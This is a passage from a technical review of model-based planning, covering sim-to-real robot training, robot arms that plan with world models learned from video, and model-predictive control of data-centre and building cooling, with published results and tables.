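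The robot plans by model-predictive control, comparing several hundred sequences of actions at each step. When the robot practises in the real world, SimDist retrains only the network that predicts the next states. This network can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, since both show what the robot's actions do. The estimates of reward and value can stay as they are because they only have to rank real situations in the right order. A peg lined up with its hole, for example, is closer to success whether or not the surfaces are slippery.

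Levy and colleagues tested this on a robot dog that crossed a Teflon-covered slope with plastic wrapped around its feet. They also had it cross pads of memory foam, which the simulator didn't model. The robot made five attempts at each of three speeds. The retrained methods had about 36 minutes of real data for the slope and 32 for the foam.

| Method | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist before any real data | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
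| Policy that imitates the simulated expert, no real data | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| SimDist after retraining | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IQL, a model-free method, after retraining | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD, a model-free method, after retraining | 0 of 15 | Not tested, because the robot became unstable |

Before retraining, the model predicted that the feet would grip the Teflon, and planning with it worked no better than simple imitation. After retraining, it correctly predicted a slip in a recording it hadn't trained on, and its average prediction error fell by three-quarters. The robot practised on the surfaces used in the tests, so the results show that it can adapt quickly to a particular surface, but not that it can handle a new one without practice.

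SimDist also improved at inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table, with 15 to 30 minutes of real data. The screwing motion transferred less well from simulation, and adding human demonstrations helped more with screwing than with inserting the peg.

When the team left out the deliberately clumsy practice and trained the model on the same amount of data from the expert alone, success at inserting the peg in simulation fell from 90% to 10%. A planner evaluates many bad actions, and it can reject them only if the model has learned what they result in.

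### Why walking transfers better

Xue and colleagues note that simulation has become the standard way to train walking robots, while most work on handling objects still relies on real-world demonstrations. Abuelsamen's survey of 113 methods for robot hands shows a growing preference for demonstrations. In 2023, methods trained in simulation outnumbered those trained on human demonstrations by 13 to 4, but in 2025 demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34. These paper counts don't prove that either approach works better.

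A simulator can be badly wrong about friction without affecting the result, as long as it is right that the robot's foot will hold. A foot that doesn't slip moves the same way whatever the exact coefficient of friction. For example, a robot that never pushes sideways with more than 15% of the force pressing its foot down will walk identically on any surface with a coefficient above 0.15. Teflon removes this margin for error. A robot needs a coefficient of about 0.10 just to stand still on the steeper, 5.7-degree part of the SimDist slope.

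A firm grip has a similar margin for error. To hold a half-kilogram object between two fingers, a robot must squeeze with about 8 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.3 and 12 if it is 0.2, so 15 newtons is enough in either case. But when a robot pushes an object across a table or turns it between its fingers, surfaces slide, and the result depends directly on friction.

Handling objects is also harder than walking for other reasons. A walking robot that misplaces its foot by a centimetre can usually correct this with its next step, but a peg a centimetre from its hole won't go in. The hand often hides the object from the camera. Each new object has an unknown weight, shape and surface, while a walking robot's body stays much the same.

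SimDist's simulated tests are consistent with this. With a tenth of the training data, the success rate for inserting the peg fell from 90% to 6%, while the walking robot's average reward fell by only 15%. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ and the manipulation tasks also depended on camera images.

In recent work, Xue and colleagues trained a G1 humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts. A human expert controlling the same robot remotely succeeded every time but was slightly slower, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time. The task mainly required picking up and putting down objects, where a firm grip helps, and the learned policy sent its commands to an existing controller that handled walking. Training used up to 64 graphics processors and often failed with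 far fewer.

*AGILE* (2026) describes policies trained in simulation that performed five tasks, including standing up and dancing, on real humanoid robots. The main failures during development came from inaccurate models of motors and contacts, and from policies that demanded movements the motors couldn't follow. Randomization and penalties for abrupt movements fixed these problems, although the team judged the real robots' performance by eye and did not measure how accurately they moved.

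Building a simulation for every new task takes a lot of work, and some companies are trying to automate it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real scene, including its objects and their physics, and generates thousands of variations of it. The company reports that policies trained only in these simulations can work for hours on real robots, and that tests in simulation predict which policies will do better.

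Other researchers want to replace the hand-written engine with a model that learns from video. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that such models still can't guarantee that objects obey physical laws. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a program look up the state of individual objects or their physical properties, information that any physics engine can provide.

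## Robot arms that plan with a model learned from video

A physics engine needs a shape, a weight and a friction coefficient for every object. A model learned from video needs none of these, because it learns from recordings how scenes change. Few recordings show robots, but many show people handling objects. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used both kinds to train V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that lets a robot arm plan its movements from camera images.

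### Video first, then robots

The first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video and no robots. The training program hid patches of each clip, and a network called the encoder turned the visible patches into features, lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture. A second network, the predictor, used these to predict the features of the hidden patches. The correct answers came from a copy of the encoder whose weights were a slowly moving average of the original's. Without this copy, the encoder could have learned to give every patch the same features, which would have made the task trivial.

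Predicting features instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The features still take up more numbers than the image does. For planning, the encoder turns fewer than 200,000 pixel values into about 360,000 feature values.

Internet video doesn't record motor commands, so a model can't learn from it what a particular command would do. The team therefore used just under 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, to predict the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Its inputs were the frames so far, the arm's position and the action. Each action was seven numbers giving the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

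The recordings needed no task or reward labels, and the team kept the failed attempts. They also trained the predictor on two-step rollouts to reduce compounding errors.

### The cross-entropy method

To give the arm a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The encoder turns this picture into goal features $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1.$$

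Here $z$ contains the features of the current image, $s$ is the arm's position, and $P$ is the model's prediction after $T$ actions. The expression adds up the differences between the predicted features and the goal features, so a low score means the predicted scene looks like the goal picture.

An arm can move by any amount in any direction, so the planner can't check every action. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly narrows a random search:

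1. Draw many action sequences at random, using a bell curve for each number in each action.
2. Predict and score the result of every sequence.
3. Keep the sequences with the best scores, and reset each bell curve to their mean and spread.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and return the final means as the plan.

Suppose the gripper has to move 8 cm to the right, and the first five draws are −6, −1, 2, 5 and 7 cm. The best two are 5 and 7, so the next bell curve has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. If the best two draws from that curve are 7.1 and 7.6, the third curve has a mean of 7.35 and a standard deviation of only 0.25. The correct move of 8 cm is now 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the planner will rarely draw it. With hundreds of draws per round, the search handles a movement this simple without trouble, but when many numbers have to be right together, it can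 settle on a mediocre plan before it has tried a good one.

The arm uses these plans in model-predictive control, which compensates for some of the model's errors. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 cm. An arm that stops halfway can cover the rest with its next action.

### Results on two real arms

Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each arm attempted each task ten times.

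| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The planner still clearly outperformed Octo on most tasks, and it did so without any recordings from these two arms.

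To compare V-JEPA 2-AC with a model that generates video, the team also adapted Nvidia's Cosmos to predict the results of the arm's actions. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 actions, or about 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and 5 with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed either object. These results show that planning with Cosmos was impractical, but not that its predictions were worse, because it considered far fewer candidates.

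Even 16 seconds is a long time for one movement of at most 13 cm. The model was also sensitive to camera position, because it had to infer from the image which way the arm's "left" and "forward" pointed, often without the robot's base in view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the tests.

People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the planner pictures of the gripper holding the object and of the object near its destination, as well as the picture of the final result. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4.

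### How far ahead the model is useful

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how close a goal has to be for this kind of planning to work without such help. They trained predictors on five existing encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1. Most of their tests used Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which Jia and colleagues found that a model had wrongly predicted an open door.

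At various points in a successful demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. The model predicted the result of each sequence $a$ and scored it by how close the prediction came to the image recorded $L$ steps later in the demonstration:

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le K}\left[1 - \cos\big(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\, z_{t+L}\big)\right].$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps in the rollout, $\hat z$ is the predicted features and $z$ the real ones, and the cosine measures how similar the two are. Alrasheed and colleagues considered the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

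With rollouts of five steps, the ranking was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder. The expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33. In recordings of a real arm, the ranking was reliable no further ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried the published V-JEPA 2-AC on these recordings, which came from a robot it hadn't trained on. It favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead, but its ranking was close to chance when the target was ten steps ahead.

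A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions, but the range stayed at ten steps. With V-JEPA 2.1, training on five-step rollouts instead of one-step rollouts increased the range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, whose predictions are perfect. The rollout stayed at five steps, and the planner could observe the result of each step before planning again.

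| Distance of the target | Success with the learned model | Success with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 76% | 92% |
| 20 steps | 40% | 41% |

Perfect prediction made almost no difference when the target lay far beyond the rollout, but added 16 percentage points when the target was within reach. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because the simulator version compared the true positions of the hand and objects instead of image features.

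The planner fails at distant targets because it rates actions by how much closer they bring the scene to the goal. Many tasks require the gripper to move into position first, which can make the scene look less like the goal. In a drawer-closing task, about 75% of random action sequences scored better than the expert's actions when the target was twenty steps away and the rollout covered only five. With a rollout of twenty steps, the expert's actions scored better than every random sequence.

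MuZero avoids this problem by adding a learned value to the end of each rollout. Here the planner uses the distance to the goal image instead, which is a poor substitute. Alrasheed and colleagues trained networks on demonstrations to judge closeness to the goal, but planning with these networks worked no better than planning with the simple distance.

### Feedback, longer rollouts and subgoals

A planner can observe the real scene more often, predict further ahead, or aim for a nearer goal. Alrasheed and colleagues tested all three with V-JEPA 2.1, making 20 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The goal was an image of the finished task.

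| What the planner observes | 5-step rollout | 30-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting image | 23% | 36% |
| A new image after every step | 30% | 52% |

Feedback added only 7 points with the short rollout but 16 with the long one. A new image shows exactly where the arm is, but a planner with a short rollout still can't work out which way to move it next.

The 30-step rollouts in the table needed six times as much computation. When the team cut the number of candidate plans to compensate, success with feedback was still 47%, so looking further ahead was a better use of computation than trying more plans. On three tasks that the planner always failed with the usual search, it also failed all 60 attempts with ten times as many candidates.

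Longer rollouts give errors more time to build up, as the simulation lemma implies, but in these tests the benefit of reaching the goal outweighed the extra error. This could change for longer tasks, where a rollout would have to cover hundreds of steps.

Subgoals helped most. When the planner kept its five-step rollout but aimed for images five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. However, these images came from an expert's solution to the same episode, with every object in the same place, and a robot in a new kitchen would have no such images. The picture of the finished task also came from the same episode. When it came from a different episode, in which the objects could be in different positions, the long rollout raised success only from 25% to 32%.

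### Telling search failures from scoring failures

Even when the goal is within reach, a planner can fail because it never tried a good action (a *search failure*) or because it ranked a bad one first (a *scoring failure*). Jia and colleagues tell the two apart by checking how the planner scores a known solution. To get tasks with known solutions, they take a short stretch of a demonstration and use its last image as the goal.

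They checked this test in PushT, the block-pushing task, by running 900 of the planner's candidate plans for each goal in the simulator. In all 17 failures classified as search failures, none of these candidates succeeded, so even with perfect scoring the planner couldn't have picked a good one. In each of the three scoring failures, at least one candidate succeeded.

After a search failure, the planner needs better candidates. In PushT, adding recorded demonstrations to the candidates raised successes from 62 to 78 out of 96 with one model, and from 68 to 82 with another. All 30 repaired cases had been search failures, and none of the 10 scoring failures improved. In another task, where an agent had to get past a wall through its only door, starting the search from demonstrations raised successes from 39 to 59 out of 64.

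When the model misjudges plans, extra candidates mostly give the planner more overrated plans to choose from. The developers need either a better model or a way to keep the robot close to what people have demonstrated. Averaging similar demonstrations without using the model worked well in Metaworld, but it relied on knowing where the hand should end up. Without this information, it solved 13 of 168 new tasks instead of 127. Averaging also solved only 3 of 64 wall tasks, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times and their average usually missed it.

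All of V-JEPA 2-AC's failures were scoring failures when Jia and colleagues tested it in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Given one successful and one failed attempt, its scoring method ranked the success higher 97% of the time when it used images of the real outcomes, but only 38% of the time when it used the model's predictions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The planner still solved 80 of the 90 tasks, but most of the tasks were very easy, and an arm that never moved would have solved 69.

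The reliable short-range rankings that Alrasheed and colleagues found look better than this result, but their main test compared an expert's actions with random ones, which are easy to beat. When they instead used slight variations of the expert's actions, about a quarter scored better than the original, even with a rollout that reached the target. A search by the cross-entropy method ends with hundreds of similar plans, so it needs much finer distinctions than the main test measured.

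### Missed grasps that the model shows as successes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares models' predictions with what real robots did. In its opening example, a robot closes its gripper just beside a piece of fruit and lifts the gripper empty. Given the starting image and the same actions, a model generates a video in which the fruit comes up with the gripper. The video looks plausible, so a test of visual quality alone would miss the error. Because the model predicts a successful grasp, a planner using it would have no basis for correcting the robot's aim.

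*智元联合英伟达等机构研究人员发布动作驱动世界模型评测平台WorldOracle* (金融界, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark of 335 real recordings. About 40% of the clips in which a robot handles something include a failed or clumsy action. The seven models tested predicted the arm's movement better than the movement of the objects. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Cosmos 3, a newer version of Nvidia's model, scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. On another measure, its score fell from 54 in the first thirty seconds to 27 over complete recordings, while the best model's fell only from 74 to 63.

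O'Shei attributes the false successes to training data in which the gripper nearly always lifts an object after closing. A controlled experiment supports the idea that demonstrations alone prepare a model poorly for planning. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained small models on 206 demonstrations of a block-pushing task. Some of the models also learned from simulated branches, in which the program randomly altered the demonstrated actions and recorded what happened.

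Models trained with and without the branches predicted the results of the demonstrators' own actions about equally well. For random actions, adding the branches to the training data cut the error in the block's position after ten steps from about 15 pixels to 7. Planning with a model trained only on demonstrations covered 44% of the target area on average, while the same network's policy covered 72% without planning. With the branches added, planning covered 78%. The SimDist experiments with a simulated peg also showed that the model needed clumsy attempts in its training data.

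Even with the branches, the planner still overestimated how well its plans would work. It predicted that the plans it chose would bring the block and pusher 10.9 pixels closer to their target positions, by the measure it was minimising, but the real improvement was 1.2 pixels.

### Policies that act directly

Most robot arms that follow written instructions don't plan with a model. They use a *vision-language-action policy*, a network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, usually after training on human demonstrations. The policy can act without comparing hundreds of predicted outcomes, but it doesn't check what its actions will lead to.

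Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two approaches. At each step, a policy called $\pi_0$ generated eight action sequences, V-JEPA 2.1 and its predictor estimated the result of each, and the robot started executing the sequence whose estimated result was closest to the target. Average success on the 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and success did not fall on any task. On seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, choosing sequences this way produced 82% of the gain that choosing them with the simulator would have produced.

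As in MuZero, the policy keeps the search to familiar actions, but the model can't help when all the policy's proposals are poor. Combining the two raised success from 25% to 49% on variations of familiar tasks, but only from 2.5% to 6% on tasks with new objects or movements. The model was also given targets from five steps ahead in an expert's solution, which the policy alone didn't have. An untrained predictor given the same targets did worse than the policy alone, so the learned model was necessary for the gain. However, the 12-point gain isn't a fair estimate of what the model would add for a robot without those targets.

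Pandya also tested whether such a combination gains more from better scores or better proposals when pushing this block. Replacing the model's scores with exact ones from the simulator increased coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator to improve the proposals instead brought no detectable gain.

In the same experiment, a policy trained purely to imitate the demonstrations covered 78.3% of the target, almost the same as the 78.4% covered by the best planner with a learned model. But the planner finished the task more often, in 33% of attempts compared with 23%.

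### Using the model only in training

Developers can also use the model just to train a policy, which the robot then runs without the model. This is called background planning, and MuZero's developers used it for video compression. Engineers can test the finished policy on a real arm before releasing it. Such tests are less reassuring for a robot that plans as it works, because each new situation starts a new search that might find another error in the model.

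Pandya found no sign of another possible benefit, that learning to predict helps the policy's network represent the scene better. Networks that also learned to predict future states performed no better than similar networks that didn't, and both did worse than pure imitation.

A policy trained in the model can also learn to exploit its errors. Reka's *WorldModelGym* points out that planning with a model and training in it both assume that actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes in the model as in reality. If the model shows missed grasps succeeding, training in it will reward a policy for missing. The same error would spoil tests of finished policies, another popular use for these models. *GigaWorld-1* examines what makes a model reliable enough for such tests, using more than 324,000 simulated runs paired with runs on real robots.

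A policy trained in advance is also less flexible than a planner. This hardly matters for a factory arm that repeats one movement all day, and the case for keeping the model out of the control loop is strong there. The case is weaker for a household robot that gets a different request every hour.

### Larger models

The most optimistic recent evidence for planning comes from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, also largely from Meta. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights, using a fixed V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The lowest prediction error they could reach with a given amount of training computation $C$ followed the curve

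$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

$A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the results, and $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the errors of the two larger models. Developers could therefore estimate a bigger model's error before training it.

In the simulated kitchen, models with lower prediction error also planned better, and new abilities appeared in a regular order as training increased. Moving the gripper to a given position took about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and doing so while holding an object took three times as many. Models began to get round an obstacle at about $10^{21}$. No model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$, even though the test counted any movement in the right direction.

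Alrasheed and colleagues found that an 81 times larger predictor didn't help, which seems to contradict this. However, they kept the rollout at five steps, and a bigger network can't predict what happens after its rollout ends. Zholus and colleagues let the planner look further ahead on harder tasks, and their models were also much larger. Only RoboJEPA models with at least 2 billion weights learned to push objects, while the biggest predictor in the Alrasheed study had about 300 million.

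Making the model larger wasn't enough in RoboJEPA either. When trained with two-step rollouts, smaller models often got around the obstacle better than larger ones. The larger models did better only after a final stage of training with ten-step rollouts and sharper images.

On a real Franka arm, the planner received one picture of the final result and no subgoals. The team also tested two versions of $\pi_0$, which received written instructions.

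| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The direct policies were better at picking and placing, the hardest task, and much worse at the others. Zholus and colleagues suspect they did worse because the word "lift" is rare in the recordings used to adapt them. A planner that works from a picture doesn't depend on which words were common in its training data. The comparison is rough, because a picture of the result gives more exact information than a short instruction and the systems trained on different data.

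V-JEPA 2-AC had picked and placed objects successfully in 50% to 80% of attempts, but it was given pictures of the intermediate stages. The objects and laboratories also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing pictures alone, although the tests with subgoals suggest that the pictures matter a great deal. Planning also remains slow. The 8-billion-parameter model needs several seconds to plan a few steps, even with several graphics processors running in parallel.

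Zholus and colleagues expect more from these models because they have improved steadily, and argue that prediction error on stored recordings can replace much of the expensive testing on real robots. But their curve of error against computation suggests that more computation alone won't be enough. For recordings of real arms, the largest training run's error is within about 3% of what the curve predicts for unlimited computation. Training on longer rollouts lowered this limit, and the team expects further progress to depend on more varied recordings. RoboJEPA also still draws its candidate actions at random, without a policy to suggest them.

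## Cooling data centres and buildings

Robot arms that plan from video need neural networks with hundreds of millions of weights or more, and these networks still predict that missed grasps will succeed. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes tests at Google in which a planner kept a large server floor cool with a simpler model, which only adds up weighted sensor readings and was fitted to three hours of data.

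### Fans, valves and sensors

The servers stand in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles, taking in cold air on one side and blowing hot air out on the other. Air handling units draw in the hot air, cool it with chilled water and blow it back into the cold aisles. The floor had many dozens of these units, each controlled by its fan speed and the opening of its water valve.

Sensors along the racks measured the temperature of the cold aisles and the difference in air pressure between cold and hot aisles, which keeps air flowing over the servers. Other sensors measured the air entering and leaving each unit. The team used the median of each local group of rack sensors, so a single broken sensor had little effect on the readings. The planner also received measurements of the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, neither of which it could influence. Engineers call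 these *disturbances*.

Before the tests, each unit had a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard device that reacts to the gap between a measurement and its target without predicting anything. Each controller regulated the temperature of the air leaving its unit, because the temperature in the cold aisles responds slowly and depends on several units at once. Independent controllers can settle into a state where some units run at full speed while others do little. This wastes energy because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed need about a third of the power of one at 90% and one at 10%.

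### The model and its three hours of practice

Let $x$ be the sensor readings, $u$ the fan and valve settings, and $d$ the disturbances. The model predicts the next readings as

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1],$$

where the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ contain the weights. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so a prediction uses the last two and a half minutes.

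The team set most of the weights to zero in advance because distant units have little direct effect. In the model, the temperature of the air leaving a unit depends only on measurements at that unit, and a cold-aisle temperature depends on at most the six nearest units. Parts of the floor with the same layout also share weights, so data from one part help fit the model for the others. Three hours of data would probably have been far too little without this knowledge of the building.

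The program started with a model that predicted no change at all. To collect data, it moved every fan and valve in a random walk:

$$u[t+1] = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t] + v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from past records of safe operation, and $\Delta$ capped the change per step to protect the hardware. After the planner took over control, the program updated the model only with readings the model had predicted badly, so that hours of steady operation wouldn't outweigh the more informative data.

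The planner then used model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it searched for the settings over the next $L$ steps that minimised

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_i \Big[\sum_s q_s\,(x_i^s[\tau] - x_{\text{target}}^s)^2 + \sum_c r_c\,(u_i^c[\tau] - u_{\min}^c)^2\Big].$$

The first part penalises temperatures and pressures that miss their targets, and the second penalises the use of fans and water. The index $i$ runs over the units, $s$ over the kinds of reading and $c$ over the two controls, and $q_s$ and $r_c$ set the size of each penalty. Each plan contained about 1,200 settings and assumed that the disturbances would not change.

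The planner had to respect the same limits as the random walk. These limits protected the equipment and kept the search away from settings the model had no data on, where the most overrated plans are likely to be. But the temperature targets were only penalties, so with a bad enough model, an aisle could still have overheated.

### Why a week of ordinary records did worse

Google already had plenty of records from the old controllers. To test whether these would have been enough, Lazic and colleagues fitted a second model to a week of them, 56 times as much data as the random walk had produced. They fitted a third to three hours in which the program always chose the settings that were best according to its current model, with no deliberate variation. They then used each model to control the floor's cooling for about a day.

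The model from the random walk cost the least to run at every combination of server load and water temperature, 3% to 11% less than the model fitted to routine records and 15% to 24% less than the third model. These figures cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, which made up 86% of the data for the random-walk model and 77% for the routine one. Over all the data, these two models cost almost the same (115.9 and 116.6), so part of the benefit of exploration was better control rather than lower cost.

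When a controller keeps the temperature steady, the records don't show how its actions affect the temperature. Suppose 10 points of extra server load warm an aisle by 1 °C, and opening a valve by 10 points cools it by 1 °C. A good controller opens the valve by 10 points whenever the load rises by 10, so the recorded temperature never changes. A model in which the load warms the aisle and the valve cools it fits these records perfectly, but so does a model in which neither has any effect. A planner using the second model would close the valve to save water. Moving the valve at random while the load is constant rules out that model within minutes.

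Real records are less extreme, but the old controllers did hold the leaving air at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn the offset and miss the valve's effect. The third model's data covered a wider range of settings, but a program that always acts on its current estimates can settle on a wrong model because it never tries anything that would expose the error.

A NIPS reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) objected that the incoming water was at a different temperature during the third model's test. The objection is fair for the overall averages, but cooling with the third model also cost more when the team compared only periods with similar water temperatures and loads.

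### How much it saved

The team gave the planner the old controllers' temperature target, ran it for a day, and compared the results with a week of ordinary operation under those controllers. The costs below are in the planner's units.

| Incoming water | Server load | Old controllers | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
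| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |

The planner was worse when cooling was easy and much better when the servers were busy. The cost saving was 6%, smaller than it appears from the table. It rose to about 9% when the planner regulated the cold aisles directly instead of the air leaving each unit. The 9% is a share of the cost of cooling the server floor, which excludes the chiller and the cooling towers.

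One day is a short test, and Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that short tests tend to overstate a new controller's savings. Their review, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, covered 104 papers on heating and cooling in real buildings. In homes, tests of less than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones. The reviewers suspect that heat stored in the building explains the difference. In winter, a planner can save energy during the test by letting the walls cool down, but the old controller then has to use extra energy to warm them up again afterwards. Lazic and colleagues also wrote that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

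### Why such a simple model was enough

Cooling isn't linear. Hu, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2016) note in *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* that the heat a ventilation system delivers depends on airflow multiplied by a temperature difference. A linear model is still nearly right when changes are small. If airflow and the temperature difference both rise by 5%, the product rises by 10.25% and the model predicts 10%. If both rise by 50%, the product rises by 125% and the model predicts only 100%. On a server floor that stays close to its targets, the changes are small nearly all the time.

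Temperatures also change slowly enough for the planner to correct its mistakes. Suppose the model estimates a valve's effect at 80% of its true size. To remove an error of 1 °C, the planner makes a change that is 25% too big and overshoots by 0.25 °C. If each change takes full effect before the next, the following correction leaves an error of only about 0.06 °C. But if the estimate is below half the true size, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. Routine records can easily produce such an estimate.

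The dense sensors matter here too, because the planner can correct only what it can measure. The data centre has a thermometer every few metres, while a robot has no comparable measurements of an object covered by the hand holding it.

Many industrial and building planners run on top of the old controllers, which gives further protection. *Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation and Model Predictive Control for Buildings* (Mostafavi, Doddi and colleagues, 2022) recommends this arrangement for buildings where engineers have already tuned the controllers. The planner only chooses targets, such as the temperature of the supply air, and the existing controllers run the equipment. If the planner stops, the building still has working controls. Google's planner instead set the fans and valves directly, and Lazic and colleagues describe limits on its actions but no automatic return to the old controllers.

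A fast controller running beneath a slow planner can also handle events the planner would miss. In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, Pritoni, Kim and colleagues describe a house where the planner schedules car charging, air conditioning and appliances over the next 24 hours. A separate rule-based controller monitors the total electric current and cuts the less important loads within a fraction of a second if the current approaches the electrical panel's limit. This controller needs no forecast, so an error in the planner's model can't disable it.

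### Savings in buildings

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that only 29% of the papers they reviewed used reliable test methods. In those papers, model-predictive control and reinforcement learning cut energy costs by an average of 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes.

The house project was one of four that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners ran in California between 2022 and 2025. The planners shifted electricity use away from hours when power was expensive, mostly by cooling or heating a building in advance. The results are preliminary, and the savings apply only to the equipment the planners controlled.

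| Site | Cut in use during the six expensive hours | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| House | 50–80% | 50–70% |
| Six small commercial buildings | About 30% | About 10% |
| Large office building | 40–65% | 50–60% |
| University campus with a chilled-water tank | About 80% | About 10% |

Researchers made up the electricity prices for these tests, so the 60% saving was not a reduction in anyone's actual bill. With a flat price, shifting demand would save no money, and only using less energy overall would lower the bill.

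The large office building, at the laboratory itself, has the longest record. Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, report 104 days of planning there between 2020 and 2025. Their model is a "grey box", a set of physical equations with fitted constants. In its simplest form, the equation for a room's temperature $T$ is

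$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T}{R} + Q,$$

where $R$ measures the insulation, $C$ the heat stored per degree, and $Q$ the heat from people, sunshine, machines and the heating or cooling system. The Berkeley model uses a slightly more detailed version for each of four zones, plus fitted curves for the power that the equipment draws.

The planner cut energy use for heating and cooling by about 40% in 2020 and 45% in 2023–24. The 2020 figure is partly due to a weak baseline, since the old controls ran the fans at nearly constant speed all year. The building's engineers then wrote simple schedules that imitated the planner but ran without a model. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) report that these schedules achieved much of the saving with far less complexity.

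In the latest tests, over 27 days in March and July 2025, the planner cut electricity use in the expensive hours by 30% in spring and 80% in summer. Erratic weather and broken compressors lowered the spring savings. Mild weather raised the summer savings, as did settings that gave slightly less weight to comfort, although no occupants complained.

### Where the 70% comes from

Despite savings like these, few buildings use planners. Henze and colleagues report that Siemens ended its work on planners around 2016 and that Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. The usual explanation is the effort the model requires, which many papers put at 70% of the total.

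Mostafavi and colleagues give the figure as "as much as 70%" and credit a 2016 paper by Atam and Helsen. *Toolbox for development and validation of grey-box building models* (De Coninck, Magnusson and colleagues, 2016) attributes it to Gregor Henze and cites *Model predictive control for buildings* (2013), a two-page opinion article. Two pages are too few to document a survey of projects, so the 70% is better treated as an experienced engineer's estimate than as a measurement.

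Zanetti and colleagues did count the days. The first version of the Berkeley planner took 239 person-days:

| Task | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and integrating the model | 79 | 33% |
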